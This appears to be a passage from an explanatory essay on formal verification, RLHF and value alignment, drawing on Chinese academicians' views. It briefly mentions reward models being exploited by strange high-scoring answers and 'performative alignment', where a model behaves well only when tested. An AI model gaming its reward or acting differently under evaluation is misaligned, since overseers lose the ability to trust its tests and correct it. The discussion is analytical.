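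The monitor needs the distance d, and if a neural network estimates d from a camera image, the proof depends on that estimate. Nobody has a complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like, so verifiers usually prove something narrower, that small changes to a particular photo do not change the answer. One contest problem about indoor robots permits camera movements of, for example, 0.01 millimetres and 0.00025 degrees. The most accurate of the traffic-sign networks recognised 96.45 per cent of German signs but only 81.50 per cent of Chinese ones, even though the test included only types of sign that the two countries share. A proof about slightly altered German photos would not have predicted that drop.

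Researchers have found a partial way round this. For an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera, they trained a second network to generate the camera's view from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. They then joined this generator to the steering network, so X is now a set of positions and headings, which an engineer can specify, instead of a set of images. But the proof covers only views that the generator can produce, which may not include low sun on a wet surface.

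Joseph Sifakis, who shared the 2007 Turing Award for model checking, raises a more fundamental objection. In model checking, a computer explores every state of a mathematical model of a system. Wu (2025), in *Turing Award Laureate*, reports Sifakis as saying in Shanghai in October 2025 that nobody can extract such a model from a neural network, so model checking cannot establish that an AI system will "never harm humans". If he meant this to cover every kind of proof, the claim is too strong for small networks, because a network's parameters define an exact function and verifiers can prove properties of it. He is right about his example, because verifiers need a specified set Y and there is no agreed one for "harm", which is a human value.

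### Evidence from the road

Carmakers can instead use driving records as evidence of safety. In November 2026 Fortune reported an analysis by the robotaxi company Waymo of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June of that year. Waymo found that its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Such a record reflects the effects of ice, cameras, software and everything else that affected the cars, and it doesn't require a formal definition of a pedestrian. For a robotaxi on ordinary city streets, it is better evidence of overall safety than any proof now available.

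A driving record is weaker evidence about rare events. If a certain kind of accident never happened in 270 million miles, an engineer could say with 95 per cent confidence that it happens less than about once in 90 million miles, provided that conditions stay the same. But conditions may change. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways that November after several entered a construction closure. After a major software update, it is also unclear how much of the old record still applies. A chemical plant has no fleet from which to collect such figures, and its operators cannot wait for explosions to estimate how often they happen. Proofs about the controller and its monitor are therefore more useful there, despite their assumptions.

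Some tools now combine the two kinds of evidence. Two of the contest's entries, both from Vanderbilt University, can test a network on samples and calculate a guarantee that holds with a stated probability. This method works better on large networks than exact proof does, but it doesn't guarantee the result for every input.

### When AI writes the proofs

The effort required has long been the practical objection to formal methods. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took experts 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), published in October, shows how quickly this is changing. Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to prove security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, and Claude found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs total 180 million lines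 (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries*).

Claude verified ordinary software, so the proofs don't show how Claude or any other AI model behaves. They also have the kind of limits that He and Hoare's designs make explicit. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 test programs that call the libraries, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux. Within those limits, the programs finish without crashing or misusing memory, but they may still compute the wrong answer.

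AI-assisted verification matters for vehicles and factories because so much of a safe machine is ordinary software, including the monitor, the fallback controller and the code that reads the sensors. Claude can now help to verify programs of this kind. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that an AI's mistakes in writing a proof matter little because a small, separately verified program checks every step and rejects an invalid proof, so the AI has to try again.

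Not all neural-network verifiers have that protection. They are large programs with bugs, and the contest deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a correct one. It also includes problems whose answers the organisers already know, to catch verifiers that "prove" false statements. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, while a chip rounds after each operation, so a result very close to the limit may come out differently on the real machine. He Jifeng worked on this gap between program and hardware in the 1990s, and it has reappeared with neural networks.

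A team at Stony Brook University used Claude to build a verifier called vibecheck in two months, and it came second among the 13 tools in the 2026 contest. But even a good verifier or a sound proof checker can't detect that an engineer has specified the wrong requirement. If someone enters the delivery vehicle's speed limit as 300 instead of 30, both will accept a proof that it never goes faster than 300.

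## Value alignment and the limits of specification

If an engineer sets a delivery vehicle's speed limit to 300 instead of 30, a colleague can spot the mistake because people know roughly how fast such a vehicle should go. There is no comparable number for checking a specification of human values, so value alignment starts from a requirement that nobody has written down in full.

He Jifeng discussed the value alignment of large models on 7 September 2023 at the Bund conference (外滩大会), a technology meeting in Shanghai. Shine's report from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference two months earlier contains nothing from him on the subject. The record of his September remarks is a newspaper summary with a few direct quotations, which 文汇报 (Wenhui Bao) published as *何积丰：大模型就像孙悟空，需设好紧箍咒* (2023). The public had known about large models for less than a year, and he compared the situation to living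 in a dark primeval jungle, where people sense danger everywhere but cannot see it clearly.

He said that large models differed from earlier AI in showing signs of general intelligence and spreading very quickly into work and daily life. He described the loss of privacy, during training or use, in more detail than any other danger. Users may have to give up either their privacy or the service. So he probably had leaks in mind when he asked for data security that July.

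His remedy was alignment, which he defined as making a system's goals consistent with human values, so that the system matches its designers' interests and expectations and has no unexpected harmful effects. These standards can conflict. For example, a company funded by advertising may want its chatbot to keep people talking as long as possible, which suits the designers but may be bad for a lonely user. He gave no rule for such cases in the reported remarks.

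He also made the comparison in the newspaper's headline himself, likening AI to Sun Wukong, the Monkey King of the 16th-century novel *Journey to the West*, and alignment to the spell the monk Tang Seng uses to tighten a band around the monkey's head. With the spell, He said, people can make sure nobody uses the technology just as they please.

The comparison suits outside control better than values. Sun Wukong obeys because the band hurts. In the terms Xiong Hui used in 2026, he is afraid to do harm but not unwilling. The spell also depends on Tang Seng's judgement. In a famous episode, Tang Seng uses it to punish Sun Wukong for killing a demon that Tang Seng had mistaken for an innocent girl.

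### Training on feedback

He Jifeng named reinforcement learning from feedback as the technical route to alignment. He described two versions. In the first, people judge the model's answers. In the second, developers write principles in advance and the system produces a first ranking of the answers.

A large model initially learns to predict the next word, a task that is not directly connected to whether an answer is good. *大模型新手指南-对齐*, a beginner's guide for users of the software library PaddleNLP, divides the remaining training into three stages. Developers first train the model on examples of good answers. They then use people's comparisons of answers to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. Finally, the large model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the large model to raise its scores.

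The usual reward model gives each answer a score r. It predicts that a person will prefer answer a to answer b with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a neighbour's private phone number. Answer a declines, and answer b gives the number. If 80 out of 100 people prefer a, the formula fits when r(a) − r(b) is ln(80/20), or about 1.39. This figure doesn't show why 20 people preferred b. They may have thought the phone number was public, or misread the question.

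In the final stage, developers usually penalise the large model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Otherwise it tends to find strange answers that the reward model scores too highly. If β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of training gives each answer a new probability proportional to

old probability × e^(r/β)

If the model declined nine times out of ten before training and β is 0.5, training multiplies the odds of declining by e^(1.39/0.5), or about 16, raising them from 9:1 to 144:1. The model then reveals the number about once in 145 requests. With β at 0.25, it does so about once in 2,300. But lowering β weakens the penalty, which gives the reward model's mistakes more influence. No positive β brings the probability of revealing the number to zero, whereas the proof about the speed limiter allowed no exceptions.

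The best-known method based on written principles is constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in December 2022. A model chooses between two answers according to a principle, such as respect for privacy, and developers train the reward model on its choices. People can read and debate the principles, which they cannot do with thousands of unexplained votes, so in that respect the method is closer to a specification. But a model still interprets "respect for privacy" in each case, so the score is again learned.

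He Jifeng concluded that the methods people use to train AI must also align with human values. He may have meant the choice of principles, or how the people who judge the answers are chosen and instructed. In his talk on 30 October 2026, according to 羊城派, he said that the depth, limits and quality of everything AI produces depend on how deeply people understand things. This is almost literally true of human feedback, since a person who misses the error in a fluent answer rewards the error. It is less true where a computer can check the answer. A proof checker can reward a model for a correct proof that nobody has read, because the rules of proof are already a complete specification.

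### "Do not reveal private data"

Privacy seems a good candidate for an exact rule. Suppose a clinic's chatbot answers patients' questions about appointments. The clinic could require that no reply contain a phone number from its records. A filter that searches every reply and deletes such numbers would enforce this for any model, however large.

But the model could write the phone number in words, or spread it over two replies. Engineers can extend the filter to cover these cases, but they can't be sure they have thought of them all. The filter would also miss a reply that says the neighbour in flat 4 is seeing a cancer specialist on Tuesday, because it contains no phone number. And when a patient asks which number the clinic has for her, the filter blocks the answer.

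A better rule controls what the model receives. Let D be the clinic's records, and D(u) the part that user u may see. If f(x, D, u) is the reply to question x, the rule is

if D(u) = D′(u), then f(x, D, u) = f(x, D′, u)

for every question x and all possible records D and D′. In other words, changing other patients' records never changes what u reads. (If the model chooses its words at random, the probabilities must be equal.) Computer scientists call this property noninterference. The clinic can achieve it without understanding the model, by having the database pass on only D(u). Engineers then need to verify only the ordinary program that controls access, which is the kind of software He's methods suit best. The proof also assumes that nobody trained the model on the full records and that the model keeps nothing from other patients' conversations.

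Someone must still decide what belongs in D(u), such as whether a mother should see her 16-year-old daughter's appointments. The law settles some of these questions, but the answers vary by country. The rule also doesn't cover inferences. The chatbot might work out from a patient's own questions that she is pregnant and mention it on a screen that her family shares, without using any forbidden record. He Jifeng's choice between privacy and service also applies here, because a chatbot without access to other patients' bookings cannot arrange for two patients to swap appointments.

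### "Be fair"

Engineers can choose from several exact rules for fairness, but the rules conflict. Suppose a bank has two groups of 100 applicants each. In group A, 80 would repay a loan, and in group B, 50 would. Equal approval requires the bank to accept the same share of each group. Equal odds requires that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in both groups, and that people who would not repay also have the same chance in both.

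If the bank could predict repayment perfectly, it could lend to exactly the people who would repay. That would satisfy equal odds but not equal approval, since the bank would accept 80 people from A and 50 from B. If it accepted 65 from each group instead, it would have to turn away at least 15 people in A who would repay and lend to at least 15 in B who would not.

A better model cannot remove the conflict. Let t be the approval rate among people who would repay, s the rate among people who would not, and p the share of the group who would repay. The approval rate for the whole group is

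tp + s(1 − p) = s + (t − s)p

Equal odds makes t and s the same in both groups, but p is 0.8 in A and 0.5 in B, so the two overall rates can match only if t = s. The bank would then be as likely to lend to people who will not repay as to people who will.

An engineer can test either rule on past loans. For a small network, a verifier might also prove that changing only an applicant's sex never changes the decision. Mathematics can show that the bank cannot satisfy every definition of fairness at once, but the choice between them depends on other things, such as why group B repays less often. If past discrimination kept its members' incomes low, the case for equal approval is stronger. Asking people to vote on which decisions look fairer would not settle the choice, because the reward model would combine their different ideas of fairness into one score. Some requests for fairness also involve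 no approval rates to compare, such as when a divorcing couple asks a chatbot for a fair summary of their dispute.

### Whose values?

*From Instructions to Intrinsic Human Values* (2023), a survey of alignment research, distinguishes human instructions, preferences and values as possible targets for alignment. A student may instruct a chatbot to write her essay, prefer that it do so without lecturing her, and still value learning to write. Developers can record her preference by asking her to compare answers, but they have to infer her values if they want to serve them.

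Chinese scholars discussed this problem at Beijing Normal University on 1 November 2026, at the launch of a state-funded project on aligning generative AI. According to 光明网's *生成式人工智能的价值观对齐研究* (2026), Tian Haiping, a philosopher at the university, distinguished two Chinese terms that both translate into English as "value alignment". Tian used 价值对齐 for the technical task of matching a system's goals and behaviour to human values and ethics, and 价值观对齐 to emphasise whose values they are and the society and culture they come from.

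Bie Rongfang, of the same university's school of artificial intelligence, said that values get lost at several points in human-feedback training and that alignment mostly affects surface behaviour. Bie thinks that answers to the alignment problem can improve but that none will be final. Ren Xiaoming of Sichuan University asked whose values should set the standard, and criticised the usual approach for assuming that designers can foresee every situation. Ren's criticism also applies to formal specification whenever engineers have to list the situations they care about. It applies less to the clinic's rule, which covers every possible question without listing any.

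The Chinese leadership has an official list of values. Xi Jinping said at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026 that the common values of all humanity should shape the values of AI. A commentary in People's Daily, *用全人类共同价值塑造人工智能价值观* (2026), lists them as peace, development, fairness, justice, democracy and freedom. Under fairness, it mostly discusses countries' equal access to AI and to making its rules, though it also calls for avoiding bias in data and algorithms. The bank could defend either of its lending rules on that basis. The commentary's demand that AI-generated content carry a recognisable and traceable digital mark is much more exact. An auditor can look for such a mark in a picture but has no similar way to check whether a chatbot promotes peace.

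### How well alignment training holds up

Even if people agreed on the values, a model would have to act on them in situations its training didn't include. 光明网 reported Bie as saying that alignment in multi-turn conversations is "distributional" rather than global. This presumably means that a model behaves well in most exchanges but not all, like the chatbot that gives away a phone number once in 145 requests.

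Speakers at the Beijing meeting also discussed evaluation scores that don't match how models behave in practice. A tester who asks that chatbot for the number 20 times has an 87 per cent chance of being refused every time, and may then call it safe. A test score covers only the questions the testers asked, whereas engineers with a verified network know which inputs the proof covers.

招, 刘 and 孔 reported Zeng Yi of Renmin University as saying in July 2026 that a large model's behaviour reflects the statistics of internet text rather than values the model has formed itself. Zeng's team listed 176 types of bad human behaviour and found fewer than 30 in current models, which Zeng took to mean that many risks had not yet appeared. But the models may never have learned the other types, or training may have reliably suppressed them. To find out, testers would have to put models in unfamiliar situations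 and look for the missing types. Even that might not be enough if a model behaves well only when tested, which is presumably what scholars at the Beijing meeting meant by "performative alignment" (表演性对齐).

### Other academicians on AI

In reported remarks, Andrew Yao (姚期智), a Turing Award winner and academician of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has put more weight on politics than He has. In June 2023 Yao discussed AI safety in Beijing with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. According to Wallstreetcn's *Turing Award winner Yao Qizhi talks with Stuart Russell* (2023), Yao thought that people needed to solve their own problems before considering how to control AI. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2025, Yao said that artificial general intelligence seemed to be arriving faster than people had imagined, which made safety more important. *WAIC2025* (宋 and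 陈, 2025) also reports his concern that a few countries and companies control the technology, and his proposal for international cooperation to share its benefits. Even a fully verified model that met all of He's technical demands could still worry Yao if a single company controlled it.

At a forum in May 2025, Gao Wen of the Chinese Academy of Engineering called cultural values a compass for AI and said that building culture into AI would help it develop in a good direction (reported briefly by Li (2025) in *Gao Wen, Academician of the Chinese Academy of Engineering*). He Jifeng would probably agree that values matter, since he said in 2023 that training methods must align with them. But Gao's reported remarks give developers no way to test whether they have followed those cultural values.

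The academician closest to He in method is Xu Zongben, who wants a mathematical theory of AI. At the same 2025 conference as Yao, Xu said researchers should study deep networks through limits, convergence and fixed points, which are inputs that a function returns unchanged. He hoped this would provide a mathematical basis for judging whether AI is truly intelligent. Verifiers could use such a theory, for instance, to show that a network's answers settle after repeated calculation, but they would still need a specification to judge whether the answers are good.

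Zheng Nanning, another member of the Academy of Engineering, described the development of AI to the conference in four stages. People first typed in knowledge and rules. Later they chose which features of the data a machine should learn from, and today machines learn from raw data and labels. In the fourth stage, which is still to come, Zheng expects machines to understand the world much as people do and act on the tasks and goals people give them. Zheng presented this as progress, but people would also write down less and less of what a machine should do, so a badly stated goal would do more damage.
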